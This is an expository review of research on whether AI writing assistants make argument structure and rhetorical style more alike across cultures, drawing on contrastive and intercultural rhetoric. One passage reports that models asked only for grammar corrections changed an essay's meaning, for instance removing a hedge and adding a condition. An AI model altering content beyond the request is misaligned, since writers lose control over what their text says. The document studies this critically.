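# Measuring Whether AI Writing Assistants Make Argument Structure and Rhetorical Style More Alike Across Cultures

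## What it means for arguments to become more alike

A writing assistant is software built on a language model that suggests, drafts or revises text for a person. According to Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, over a billion people use language models each week, and help with writing is the most common use. Because a few models serve writers in many countries, some researchers fear that people who learned to argue in different ways will end up arguing in the same way. This is usually called homogenization, which means that texts by different writers become more alike than they would have been without the assistant. The word covers several distinct changes, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

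### One argument, written twice

Suppose a newspaper asks its readers whether the town should close its main shopping street to cars on Saturdays. One reader sends this:

> The town should close Market Street to cars on Saturdays. Shoppers stay longer when they can walk in the road, and their children are safer. The closure need not disrupt deliveries, because the vans can come before nine.

Another sends this:

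> Last June a burst pipe shut Market Street to cars for a Saturday. My sister, who sells bread there, expected an empty shop, but people strolled down the middle of the road and stayed until closing time. Nobody had to pull a child out of the way of a car. The delivery vans had come and gone by nine. Perhaps we should close the street every Saturday.

Content is what each reader wants and why, and it is much the same in both letters. Vocabulary is the choice of words, and the blunt letter could swap "shoppers" for "customers" without any other change. Argument structure is which claims a text makes, what supports them, and in what order they appear. The blunt letter is deductive, with its main claim first, while the bread-shop letter is inductive and leads up to its claim. Rhetorical style is how a text addresses and persuades its reader, and here it includes the mention of the sister, the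 "perhaps" and the "we". Structure can change while style stays the same, since the writer of the bread-shop letter could move the last sentence to the top and still mention the sister.

The categories overlap a little. A story about one Saturday is a different sort of support from a general statement about shoppers, so the two letters also differ slightly in content. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a study of essays on public debates, treats an essay's main claim and supporting reasons as content. For structure, it records each paragraph's role (thesis, support, concession, proposal and so on) and position, and separately notes whether the paragraph argues, explains, narrates or describes. In these terms, the bread-shop letter opens with support, told as narration. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), an experiment with 47 writers, instead uses "structural" similarity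 to mean similar patterns of parts of speech. This measures grammar and would not show where either letter puts its claim.

Texts can become more alike in one layer and not in another, so it matters which layer a study measures. In one experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people reworked a first draft written by an AI. The draft's effect on wording was large at first but had nearly vanished by the final version. When the researchers compared embeddings, however, the texts were still more similar to one another than texts written without AI were.

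An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A trained model produces the list so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a computer can then score how alike any two essays are. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) used 3,072 numbers to represent each essay in its experiment. No single number stands for "claim first" or "hedged". The embedding mixes subject and manner, so the two Market Street letters would probably get similar numbers, even though any reader can see that their arguments run in opposite directions.

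To study the order of an argument's parts, researchers need to label them. They can have people label every text or use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores texts in place of a human rater. Kim and colleagues used an LLM judge to label every paragraph in nearly 25,000 essays, far more than a team of readers could manage, and checked its labels against human ones.

### Three kinds of assistance

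Inline suggestions appear at the cursor while a person types, and the writer can accept them with a keystroke or keep typing. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common way that AI suggestions enter writing. The suggestions are short, and Agarwal and colleagues capped theirs at ten words. A suggestion of that length can't lay out a whole argument, but it can supply the next step, which sets up the one after. When people in that experiment wrote about their favorite food, the most frequent suggestions included "is pizza because" and "is sushi because", which complete a claim and begin a reason. The question itself asked for a reason, so the "because" was not due to the model alone. Still, a writer who had meant to open with a scene in a grandmother's kitchen would have to ignore such a suggestion to do so.

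Bhat and colleagues studied how such interruptions affect planning. They interviewed 19 writers over replays of their own sessions and analyzed the logs of 1,291 more, about a third of whom wrote without an assistant. Writers described breaking off their own train of thought to judge the sentence on the screen. One said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." They then tended to build on topics that the suggestions had introduced, even in passages they typed themselves. The researchers had set the assistant to generate suggestions favoring one view of social media, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an ordinary email program, though the mechanism seems more likely to.

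An assistant revising a draft can keep its order or rebuild it, and which it does depends a good deal on the request. About two-thirds of work-related writing requests to ChatGPT ask for changes to existing text, according to Harvard D3, a research institute that summarized a large study of ChatGPT use. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) ran 1,375 student essays through a model with three different instructions and followed one essay closely. A plain request to improve that essay polished the prose and kept the structure of the argument. A request for stronger structure and counterarguments produced a new thesis statement and several layers of reasoning that the student had not written.

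However, models can change more than they are asked to. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and found changes of meaning even when they asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The corrected version dropped the "perhaps" and added the condition "until we can implement them efficiently". Stories seem to be affected too. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, model rewriting made the narratives read less like events unfolding and more like distant recollections, with fewer words that mark cause. An instruction to preserve the author's voice made these changes smaller but mostly didn't alter their direction. After such rewriting, the bread-shop letter might still be classed as inductive but lose much of what made it persuasive.

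When an assistant writes a whole draft from a prompt, the claim, the reasons and their order are on the page before the person has written a line. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* by asking 120 people to answer letters from voters as if they worked for a legislator. Participants who could request single-sentence suggestions still had to plan the flow of the reply, and about half of their final text came from the suggestions. For those who received full drafts, the share was about 76%, and they sent a quarter of the replies unchanged. The study used an early model, and the percentages would surely differ today, but the division of labor between writer and tool follows from the tool's design.

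*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* similarly found that a complete answer from the AI drew writers toward its text more than a loose scaffold did. But the complete answer always came with an analytical task and the scaffold with a creative one, so the task may explain some or all of the difference.

The amount of text a person gets relative to their effort is a poor guide to how much each of the three kinds affects an argument's structure. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) proposes a scale of this sort, the "amplification ratio", which divides the information in the system's output by the information in the user's input. A one-line request for an essay and a click on a grammar correction both score high, but the correction ordinarily leaves the order of the argument unchanged.

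People also mix kinds of assistance, or decline them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave 55 people a chatbot for an essay on money and happiness. Twelve would not use it to generate their essay, and another 16 used it only lightly. These 28 people's essays resembled those of the control group. An experiment that averages over everyone with access to an assistant may therefore understate the effect of heavy use.

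### Four outcomes under one name

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines homogenization as reduced diversity across users' outputs, whether in claims, themes, examples, narrative elements or phrasing. This definition is sensible, but it treats all users as one group. A claim about cultures involves at least two groups, so four different outcomes are possible.

The table uses invented numbers. A hundred people in each of two countries write to the newspaper about Market Street, and each letter opens with its claim, a story, or a neutral survey of both sides. The top row is the baseline, which shows how each group writes without the assistant.

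| | Country A: claim / story / survey | Country B: claim / story / survey |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 / 20 / 0 | 30 / 70 / 0 |
| Each group grows more uniform inside | 95 / 5 / 0 | 10 / 90 / 0 |
| The groups move closer together | 60 / 40 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| B moves toward A | 80 / 20 / 0 | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| Both move to a pattern neither had | 5 / 5 / 90 | 5 / 5 / 90 |

Within-group similarity (how alike texts are inside one cultural group) and between-group similarity (how alike they are across two groups) can move in opposite directions. In this example, when the letters within each country become more alike, the countries end up further apart than they began. When the gap between the countries nearly closes, the letters within each country become more varied. A study may find that American students' essays have become more uniform, but that alone doesn't show whether Americans and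 Indians argue more alike.

To show that a cultural difference is fading, a researcher needs evidence that the groups differed at baseline and that the difference then narrowed by more than a general rise in similarity would explain. A rise in between-group similarity is also not enough by itself. If an assistant adds the same polite opening sentence to every letter, every pair of letters becomes more alike, within countries and across them, but the rest of each letter still differs by country as much as before.

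A claim of Westernization also requires evidence that Indian writing moved toward American writing, rather than the reverse. A similarity score between two essays cannot provide this evidence because it is the same whichever essay comes first. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared Indians who had the assistant with Americans who did not, and Americans who had it with Indians who did not.

Movement toward another group is also easy to confuse with movement toward a new pattern. If a model's writing resembles American writing, a writer who drifts toward the model will seem to drift toward American writing. Inoshita and colleagues address part of this problem by including essays that the model wrote alone, so they can check whether assisted essays land near the model's, between the model's and the students', or somewhere else. Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays revised by models shifted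 in a common direction on a map of embeddings, into a region that contained no human essays. Their writers all came from one pool of university students, so the finding is evidence of a new pattern but doesn't show that cultures became more alike.

All of these movements can happen without a language model. *New Directions in Contrastive Rhetoric* (Connor, 2002) describes job application letters by Finnish, Flemish and American writers, collected over ten years, that differed less between the groups over time. It also describes one group deliberately moving toward another to win funding: Finnish scientists, who tended to put their main point later than English speakers did, attended workshops that taught them to write grant proposals in a "so-called Western style". Connor suspected that proposals to the European Union, whose judges come from many countries, were settling into a "Eurorhetoric"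 that followed no single nation's norm. Any study that compares writing before and after the arrival of chatbots has to allow for drift that was already under way.

### Who counts as a culture

Comparing arguments across cultures requires sorting the writers into groups. Researchers sort them by a proxy for culture, usually place or language. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers, found 37 that used geographical region, 35 that used language and 17 that used both. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) found that 36% of the papers it reviewed used nationality.

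Critics object to treating countries as cultures. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) argues that national labels hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within a country, and treat culture as fixed when people constantly contest and remake it. The same dispute arose before language models in contrastive rhetoric, the study of how first language and culture shape the organization of writing, which began with a 1966 paper by the linguist Robert Kaplan. Connor concedes that the field had largely taken cultures to be national, stable and uniform, and she reports teachers' complaints about labeling students by their first language. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) accepts such proxies for culture as partial but still useful, as long as nobody mistakes them for the whole.

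The same essays could show convergence under one definition of culture and none under another. Agarwal and colleagues counted people as Indian or American if they were born in that country and had lived there all their lives. Their 60 Indian participants listed 18 languages between them. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) instead groups writers by first language, or L1. A Tamil speaker from Chennai and a Hindi speaker from Delhi belong to one culture when writers are grouped by nationality, but to two when they are grouped by language. A Londoner and a New Yorker who both grew up speaking English belong to two cultures by nationality and one by language.

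Agarwal and colleagues used a questionnaire on personal values to check that their two groups differed, and the groups' scores diverged on eight of ten. This is decent evidence that the nationality label corresponds to a real difference, but it does not show that Indians and Americans order their arguments differently.

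## The case that cultures organize arguments differently

Researchers who study writing have argued since the 1960s that people from different cultures order their arguments differently. The idea came out of American colleges, where many foreign students had mastered English sentences but still could not write an acceptable term paper. Their instructors left comments such as "Lacks organization" or "The material is all here, but it seems somehow out of focus." Kaplan argued in *Cultural thought patterns in intercultural education* (1966) that these comments were accurate, but that the students were following a sequence of thought their American readers did not expect.

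Language teachers already compared the grammar of a student's first language with English grammar, and Kaplan wanted them to compare paragraphs in the same way. He reasoned that logic, in the everyday sense of the word, grows out of a culture, so rhetoric, which depends on logic, must differ between cultures too. He added that rhetoric changes over time within a culture, as tastes change. If so, a cultural pattern could fade within a generation even without writing assistants.

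### Kaplan's compositions and diagrams

Kaplan gathered English compositions by foreign students for two years, from the fall of 1963 to the fall of 1965. He discarded 99 because their language groups were too small and kept 598, in three groups:

| Group | Compositions | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Semitic | 129 | 126 Arabic, 3 Hebrew |
| "Oriental" | 381 | 135 Japanese, 110 Chinese, 57 Korean, 40 Cambodian, 27 Thai, 12 others |
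| Romance | 88 | 83 from Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking backgrounds, 5 others |

The composition totals add up, but the compositions don't correspond neatly to the patterns that made the paper famous. A footnote limits Kaplan's term "Oriental" to Chinese and Korean, so the pattern he describes under that name excludes the Japanese compositions, the largest set. The English pattern is based on published prose and composition textbooks. The Russian pattern is based on a single paragraph from a translated political article, because Kaplan had discarded the only composition he had from a Russian student.

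He also did not report how many compositions followed each pattern. He picked a few paragraphs and examined what each sentence contributed to the topic. His model of English writing was a passage by the historian Thomas Macaulay on the court of Charles II. It opens with the general statement that the palace was the center of political intrigue and fashionable life, and every later sentence illustrates it.

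In Kaplan's account, Arabic writers set parallel statements side by side where an English writer would make one depend on another. In one of his examples, a student's story about earning a bicycle by passing exams, seven of the eleven sentences begin with a linking word such as "and", "but" or "so". Kaplan counted thirteen such words in the 210-word text. He gave no comparable count for an American student's story, so it is hard to know how unusual thirteen is.

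Kaplan described Chinese and Korean writing as an "approach by indirection", in which the writer circles a subject without addressing it directly. In his example, a Korean student defining college education begins with what a college is, moves on to everyone's need for education, then to human progress and civilization, and ends by remarking that the importance of college education hardly needs a mention. Kaplan conceded that this student's English was weaker than the other students'. He also considered whether the student had trouble with abstract thought, but judged this unlikely in a mathematics major.

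Kaplan thought writers of French and Spanish had much more freedom to digress than writers of English. One French speaker's comparison of Swiss and American traffic law ends by discussing the damage done by Swiss wine. In the Russian paragraph, the last of three sentences takes up about three quarters of the text, and Kaplan judged at least half of that sentence's many parts irrelevant to the main idea.

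Kaplan summed this up in five small drawings. English is a straight line, Semitic a zigzag and Oriental a spiral, while the lines for Romance and Russian veer off to the sides. He was more careful about these drawings than their reputation suggests. He introduced them with the word "superficially" and asked for much more detailed and accurate descriptions. He acknowledged that the categories overlap, since Ezra Pound wrote circular paragraphs in English and William Faulkner wrote wildly digressive ones.

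Kaplan wrote that English readers expect both deductive paragraphs, which begin with the general statement, and inductive ones, which begin with examples and end with it. He thought they would not accept material that does nothing for the central idea. His straight line therefore doesn't mean "main claim first", and a researcher who records only where the main claim appears would miss most of what he described.

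To teach the English pattern, he had students put scrambled paragraphs back in order and fill in outlines under ready-made topic sentences. He knew this was training in imitation. He quoted, and agreed with, the anthropologist Edward Sapir's warning that a culture which spreads too far from home degenerates into imitation. But he made an exception for students who needed English for a short stay before going home. They needed only "a form acceptable in this time and in this place." If writing assistants favor the English pattern, that exception would hardly cover people who use them at home for everything they write.

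### John Hinds and the four-part pattern

A foreign student's essay can seem badly organized just because the student's English is weak. John Hinds, an American linguist who specialized in Japanese, avoided this problem by studying what Japanese professionals wrote for Japanese readers. His 1983 study used a popular daily column in the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*. As Premaratne recounts in *Digression and indirectness in Japanese writing* (2013), Hinds found that the columns introduced a topic, developed it, shifted abruptly to something new, and closed with an indecisive conclusion. He also surveyed readers and found that people in Japan valued this pattern highly. Premaratne cautions that Hinds worked from sentence-by-sentence translations, which can drop the small words that connect the parts of a text.

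The pattern is called *ki-shō-ten-ketsu*, after its four parts: the topic, its development, a surprising turn and the conclusion. It comes from four-line Chinese poetry. *Principles of Japanese Discourse* (Maynard, 2009), a handbook for learners of Japanese, illustrates it with a seven-sentence text about copying.

In the *ki*, the writer recalls that people once had to copy information by hand and sometimes made mistakes. The *shō* adds that copying machines made the job quick and accurate. The *ten* then opens with a connective that means "by the way" and turns to travel, though an English reader would probably expect the piece to be about the benefits of photocopiers. Going by car, the writer says, is convenient but leaves little impression of a place, whereas a person on foot experiences it firsthand. Only the *ketsu* joins the two subjects, concluding that copying by hand is sometimes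 better because people remember what they copy and can use it later.

An English editor could easily make this text deductive by moving the claim about copying by hand to the top and introducing the passage about cars as an ordinary analogy, with "in the same way". The reasons would be the same, but the edit might change how readers interpret the text. Maynard suggests that the original can also be read as a criticism of modern life and its excess of technology, which the writer never states. The unexplained jump from photocopiers to cars gives readers a reason to look for a point that covers both, and they have less reason to look once the first sentence has stated that the subject is copying.

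Experts disagree somewhat on how to label the parts. Maynard finds the central message of the copying text at the end, whereas *Kishoutenketsu and the 5-Paragraph Essay*, a note for teachers, puts the thesis of such texts in the *ten*. Maynard also shows that a short text about why people mumble to themselves fits both the four-part pattern and a plain division into beginning, middle and end. An essay about breaking in a frying pan fits neither and follows a five-part scheme from Buddhist rhetoric. According to *Contrastive Rhetoric and the Japanese Writer*, Hinds held that Japanese, like English, has a variety of typical patterns for organizing a text.

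### "Quasi-inductive" order and the reader's share of the work

In 1990 Hinds extended his claim from Japanese to Korean, Chinese and Thai. He thought English readers first assume a text is deductive and, if it isn't, assume it is inductive. Expository writing in the four Asian languages often fitted neither pattern, so he called it "quasi-inductive". Maynard lists three features of this writing: the writer delays stating the text's purpose, the pieces of information relate only loosely to a general topic, and the conclusion does not have to follow directly from what came before. In an ordinary inductive text, by contrast, the evidence together supports the final claim.

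Premaratne describes the same work a little differently, saying that the writer only implies the main idea, toward the end, and never states it outright. This difference would affect claim counts. A person or an LLM judge labeling paragraphs should find a conclusion at the end of a quasi-inductive text if Maynard's description is right, but might find none if Premaratne's is, and could then mark the text down as a weak argument when it was a successful piece of another kind. Maynard explains that some Japanese writing aims to get readers to think about an issue from several angles and reach their own conclusion, rather than to persuade them of the writer's.

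This fits Hinds's earlier proposal (1987) that in some languages the writer is mainly responsible for making a text clear, and in others the reader is. English is writer-responsible, so writers are expected to use transitions ("for this reason", "on the other hand") to show how each step connects to the next. Japanese is reader-responsible, and readers expect to work out many of these connections themselves. The writer of the copying text, for example, never explains what cars have to do with photocopiers.

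Hinds presented this as a tendency, as *The Reader-Writer Responsibility Scale as a Basis for Practice* stresses, but others have stated it much more flatly. Language Log's *Is English a "writer-responsible language" and Chinese, Korean, and Japanese "reader-responsible languages"?* quotes a George Mason University text that says people in Asian cultures "expect ambiguity and imprecise writing". The same text usefully reports that many foreign students could not see why their American teachers cared so much about an explicit thesis. But researchers have done little to establish exactly what makes a text reader-responsible, as Salski and Dolgikh noted in *Reader Versus Writer Responsibility Revisited* (2018), three decades after Hinds proposed the distinction.

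If people grow up with different patterns, they should also read differently, and several researchers have tested this. In *Cross-cultural differences in written discourse patterns*, Kitano (1990) had Japanese and American readers at universities rate six Japanese texts for qualities such as unity, focus and coherence, each group in its own language. Kitano expected the Japanese to give clearly higher scores, but the two groups agreed to a considerable extent, and most results were not significant. The Americans gave lower scores to the texts they thought least like English writing, but people who dislike a text for any reason may be quicker to call it foreign.

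Memory tests have come out better for Hinds's side. Premaratne describes a 1987 experiment in which William Eggington gave Korean readers one text in a linear order and another in the traditional Korean order. They remembered both equally well at first, but a week later they remembered significantly more of the traditional one. In 2001, Jan Spyridakis and Waka Fukuoka found that Japanese readers recalled more of a text when its thesis came at the end, while the order seemed to make no difference to Americans. If the difference were only a stereotype about Asian prose, I wouldn't expect it to affect what people remember.

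### Comparisons with larger samples

Hiroe Kobayashi's 1984 study is probably the best of the early evidence on order, because it separates the language people write in from where they live. According to Premaratne, Kobayashi collected 678 compositions, three from each of 226 students, and recorded where the general statement came. American students tended to put it at the beginning. Japanese students in Japan, writing in Japanese, tended to put it at the end. Two other groups of Japanese students wrote in English. Those studying in the United States wrote more like the Americans, while those majoring in English in Japan wrote more like the Japanese students who wrote in Japanese.

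The pattern seems most likely to have come from schooling and surroundings. The Japanese language was not the cause, since the English majors in Japan kept to the pattern in English. Nor was a fixed way of thinking, or the students in America would have kept to it too. However, students who go abroad may differ from those who stay at home in other ways.

Other genres show similar tendencies. Kenneth Kong's 1998 study of thirty business letters from Hong Kong, also in Premaratne's review, found that writers preferred to give reasons before the request in Chinese letters and after it in English ones. In 1996 Maynard examined 38 opinion columns from a Japanese newspaper company and found that writers put their own judgments toward the end of both columns and paragraphs. Ron and Suzanne Wong Scollon compared reports of one political meeting in fourteen newspapers from Hong Kong and mainland China.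 They found the Chinese version of the four-part pattern in the English-language papers as well as the Chinese ones, which also suggests that such patterns belong to communities of writers more than to languages.

Differences also appear in metadiscourse, the words that guide the reader or show the writer's attitude, such as "however", "perhaps" or "as you know". In 1993 the Finnish linguist Anna Mauranen compared economics papers written in English by Finnish and Anglo-American academics. The Anglo-American writers used more phrases that comment on the text itself, such as "in the next section we show". Mauranen connected the Finns' restraint with politeness and a preference for leaving things implicit. Her design is strong because the genre, discipline and language were the same for both groups. She also found this difference outside Asia, between groups that share much of their academic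 culture.

In a 1988 study, the linguist Ulla Connor analyzed 47 letters, faxes and electronic messages that a Japanese and an American manager at a drug company had exchanged over two years. The American criticized openly, while the Japanese manager was more indirect. In one report, the Japanese manager needed money to train new salespeople, but he only tentatively suggested extra funding and never asked for it directly. The American reacted badly and did not support the plan. Two people can't represent two countries, though, and the Japanese manager may simply have been cautious.

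### From contrastive to intercultural rhetoric

Connor did more than anyone else to change the field Kaplan started. In her 1996 survey of the field, she still wrote that each language has "rhetorical conventions unique to it", a line Chien quotes in *The role of Chinese EFL learners’ rhetorical strategy use* (2007). In the following decade, she proposed renaming contrastive rhetoric "intercultural rhetoric". Critics were writing about the field as if it had not changed since Kaplan's diagrams, and she wanted a term for what researchers were by then doing.

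Their work had broadened from student essays to research articles, grant proposals and business letters, each with its own conventions. They interviewed writers and observed them at work as well as analyzing the finished text. They also stopped treating national culture as the only culture that matters. A Finnish biologist writing a grant proposal belongs to a country, a discipline and a laboratory, and any of these may explain why the main point comes late. Connor was also interested in what happens when cultures meet, as when the Finnish scientists attended workshops on Western-style proposals, whereas Kaplan had compared cultures side by side.

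She kept the central idea that a writer's background leaves regular traces that researchers can find by comparing texts, but she insisted that the comparison be fair. In 2005, she and Ana Moreno argued that any such study needs a *tertium comparationis*, a shared basis for comparison such as the same genre and task. Kaplan's contrast between student compositions and a page of Macaulay would not meet this standard, though Mauranen's economics papers come much closer.

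Researchers in intercultural rhetoric have also questioned Kaplan's assumption that foreign students should adapt to American readers. Mackenzie (2015), in *Rethinking Reader and Writer Responsibility in Academic English*, asks whether research articles in English have to follow the linear "Anglo" pattern, or whether scholars should be free to use patterns from their first languages, such as leaving the main point until the end. Those who favor this freedom have the most to lose if an AI assistant moves every claim to the top without telling the writer.

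Some critics doubt that there are cultural differences to lose. Ryuko Kubota, Paul Kei Matsuda, and Bernard Mohan and Winnie Lo have raised serious objections to the evidence or to how the field thinks about culture. Xiaoming Li, who had earlier compared what Chinese and American teachers consider good writing, answered the critics in a 2014 article whose title asks whether cultural differences are "a mere fiction". She argued that the differences are real and still worth studying.

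I think the best argument for this position is that two groups can overlap a great deal and still differ on average. Finding many direct Japanese writers and many indirect American ones therefore does not refute a claim about tendencies. Evidence that these tendencies are changing does not refute it either. Maynard reports growing criticism of *ki-shō-ten-ketsu* within Japan, where Takeshi Shibata proposed in 1992 that some texts should state the conclusion at the start and again at the end. This criticism is evidence that Japanese writers did use the pattern, though it may well have made the pattern less common since.

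### What a supporter would claim today

A careful supporter no longer needs Kaplan's premise that logic itself varies between cultures. Psychologists who study dialectical reasoning have evidence of their own on how people think, and the claims about writing can stand or fall without it. They come down to something like this:

- When writers from two cultures do the same task in the same genre, the share who put the main claim late differs between the groups. The best-supported case is Japanese students writing in Japanese compared with Americans writing in English. This is a difference in proportions, like the 30/70 and 80/20 splits in the invented Market Street letters, and it predicts little about any one writer.
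- Groups also differ in how much they guide the reader, and they may do so even when their claims come in the same order. A researcher can test this by counting transitions, previews and hedges per thousand words. Mauranen's result supports it for Finnish and Anglo-American economists, but not for every pair of cultures.
- Some writers carry these habits into English, and teaching can change them. This is the least secure of the claims about texts. Chien examined English essays by 40 university students in Taiwan and found that most were in the direct Anglo-American style. Interviews with students pointed to their teachers' instruction as a likely reason. A supporter can accept this result, since Kaplan's whole program assumed that students could learn the English pattern, but it does mean that a baseline in English may show much less difference than one in Chinese.
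- Readers remember more of a text when it follows an order they know. The Korean and Japanese experiments support this, although the Americans in the 2001 study remembered as much either way.

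## The case that these cultural patterns were never properly shown

Critics of this research doubt that anyone has separated the effect of national culture on writing from the effects of schooling, fluency, genre and period, though they mostly accept that people learn to write from those around them. If the critics are right, claims that writing assistants have erased cultural patterns lack a sound baseline.

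### Essays in a second language

Kaplan used essays written in English to infer how Arabic, Chinese and Korean speakers organize an argument. In 1985, Bernard Mohan and Winnie Lo argued that English essays could not support such an inference. They saw no marked difference in how Chinese and English expository texts are organized, so they looked to teaching for the cause of Chinese students' difficulties. They reported that English lessons in Hong Kong concentrated on correct sentences and gave much less attention to organizing a whole essay. People also learn to organize essays late, even in their first language. A student who hasn't learned this yet will digress in any language, and an American teacher may mistake a Chinese student's digressions for Chinese rhetoric.

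One remedy is to have the same people write in both languages, as Hirose (2003) did with Japanese students of English in *Comparing L1 and L2 organizational patterns in the argumentative writing of Japanese EFL students*. Most of them used deductive order in both. A class blog, *Article review Hirose (2003)* (2019), reports that the sample was 15 students, only three of whom used inductive order. In a wider project, Hirose compared two groups with different levels of English, and most students again used deductive order in both languages. Students can't carry an inductive habit from Japanese into English unless they have it in Japanese, and most of these students did not.

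Hirose also found no significant correlation between how well students organized their Japanese essays and how well they organized their English ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that people simply copy their first-language organization into a second language, because with 15 students a correlation has to be above about 0.5 to reach significance, and the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Some students had trouble organizing their essays in both languages, as Mohan and Lo would expect.

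Defenders of cultural rhetoric can reasonably reply that Hirose's students had studied English and may have carried deductive order from their English classes into their Japanese writing. Kobayashi's 1984 study had found that Japanese students writing in Japanese put their general statement at the end. The two studies used different students and tasks, so their results may not conflict. But if English teaching did change how young Japanese people write Japanese, Hirose recorded a cultural difference that was already fading, and her results alone can't distinguish this from a difference that never existed.

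Uysal (2008), in *Tracing the culture behind writing*, tried to separate these possibilities by asking writers about their schooling. Eighteen Turkish adults living in the United States each wrote one argumentative essay in Turkish and one in English, and then explained their choices in interviews. Eleven had learned to write essays in both languages and seven only in Turkish. Uysal found that habits moved in both directions between the languages, and could trace most of them to what teachers had taught. Uysal (2012), in *Argumentation across L1 and L2 Writing*, reported what the 36 essays contained:

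| Feature | Turkish essays | English essays |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit main claims and sub-claims | 65 | 77 |
| Pieces of evidence | 66 | 64 |
| Rebuttals of the other side | 10 | 9 |
| Citations of other people as evidence | 5 | 1 |
| Rhetorical questions | 35 | 6 |
| Metaphors, sayings and other figurative language | 47 | 12 |

The writers built their arguments from nearly the same parts in both languages, but their style changed a great deal. All 18 stated their claims openly in both. Some who had never studied English composition still rebutted the other side, so Uysal concluded that rebuttal was part of Turkish argument too. The Turkish essays contained significantly more words of certainty, such as "always" and "definitely", than the English ones.

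The interviews make it harder to attribute all of these patterns to culture. Some writers had left questions out of their English essays because they thought Americans would not like them. Their Turkish teachers had encouraged questions, and had also taught them to support a point by quoting famous people such as Atatürk. These explanations fit a cultural difference passed on through schools. But the main reason writers gave for using less figurative language in English was that they did not know enough suitable words and phrases. That is a matter of fluency, though someone who had only the English essays would probably have concluded that Turks write plainly.

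The design has a flaw that the interviews can't fix. Every Turkish essay was about whether success depends on luck, and every English essay was about whether immigrants should adopt local customs. Uysal chose different topics so that people would not translate their first essay, but this meant that the language, the topic and the intended reader all changed together. Writers may just use more proverbs when the topic is luck than when it is immigration. Assigning each topic to half the writers in each language would have solved this problem.

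### Old forms and present-day writing

Researchers have often attributed the way Chinese students write to the eight-legged essay, a form that candidates for the imperial civil service had to use for about five centuries. According to Chien, it opened without a thesis and had eight prescribed parts, and each of the last four contained a pair of contrasting paragraphs, the "legs". Kaplan thought its influence explained the circling he saw in Chinese students' English.

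China abolished the imperial examinations in 1905, and few of the students whose essays researchers have studied would have practiced the eight-legged essay that the examinations had once required. Xu (2015), in *Indirectness in Chinese Students' Academic Essays*, thinks the form probably has little influence on Chinese writing now, in which case students can hardly transfer it into English. Xu also notes that when Guanjun Cai argued in 1993 for the form's continuing influence, his example was an essay from the late Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912. Liu (2011), in *More than Ba Gu Wen (Eight-Legged Essay) and Confucianism*, complains more generally that researchers explain almost every difference or similarity between Chinese and English texts by old rhetorical forms or traditional culture.

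*Chinese Rhetoric and Writing* (Kirkpatrick and Xu, 2012) offers the fullest answer. It traces Chinese rhetoric through its main stages over several thousand years and rejects the view that Chinese students bring to English "culturally nuanced rhetorical baggage that is uniquely Chinese and hard to eradicate." A tradition that long contains many ways of arguing, so a researcher who picks one to represent it needs to show that people still use it.

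The four-part pattern, called *ki-shō-ten-ketsu* in Japanese and *qi-cheng-zhuan-he* in Chinese, is a harder case because people still teach it. Critics have questioned how common it is and what it means. Ryuko Kubota objected in 1997 that Hinds had generalized about Japanese prose from a single newspaper column. She added that Japanese experts disagree about what the four parts are for, and that Western languages have influenced Japanese writing since the nineteenth century. Western scholars had treated the third part, the "turn", as a digression and as proof of Asian indirectness. In 2003 David Cahill drew on Chinese and Japanese authorities to argue that the turn usually develops the essay further by another means, much as an English writer might bring in a contrast or a new example.

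If Cahill is right, some of the difference between East Asian and English essays comes from how researchers translated one word. His reading fits some texts better than others. The turn in Maynard's copying text really is abrupt, though it works as an analogy, and English writers use analogies too. They would normally announce the analogy, but a difference in signposting is smaller than a difference in the order of thought.

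Defenders can reply that a form need not survive intact to affect how people write. Jordan, in *Rhetoric's Outliers in Second Language Writing*, describes a 2002 reading study by Chu and colleagues, who agreed that *qi-cheng-zhuan-he* is not a rigid structure but held that its "essence" underlies many Chinese ways of writing. They also reported that teachers in Taiwan stressed these conventions when teaching Chinese texts. This is much better evidence than a Qing dynasty essay because it concerns living teachers who pass the form on. But an "essence" is hard to test. If a text can depart from the four parts and still count as an example, a researcher needs to say beforehand which texts would not count.

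### Nation, discipline and genre

In 1991, Gordon Taylor and Tingguang Chen compared the introductions to scientific papers by Anglo-American scientists writing in English, Chinese scientists writing in English, and Chinese scientists writing in Chinese. They found the same underlying structure in all three groups, with variations by field as well as nationality. Chinese scientists did tend to say less about earlier research. But anyone comparing a Chinese engineering paper with an American biology paper could easily have mistaken a habit of engineers for a Chinese one.

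Uysal's interviews contain similar cases. One writer who argued from an imaginary situation thought he had picked this up from economics, where authors use simple made-up cases to refute an opponent. Physics articles, which sometimes invent stories to explain an experiment, had encouraged the use of anecdotes. Without the interviews, these choices would look like personal or Turkish habits.

Ana Moreno, a Spanish linguist who has worked with Connor, has produced some of the most careful evidence on how nation and discipline together affect writing. She describes it in a published conversation, Moreno and Burgess (2026), *From Contrastive to Intercultural Rhetoric*. In a 2021 study, she examined how social scientists promote their own research in the closing sections of articles in English and Spanish journals. She paired each English article with a Spanish one of the same type, from the same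 field and period, on a similar topic, such as gender violence.

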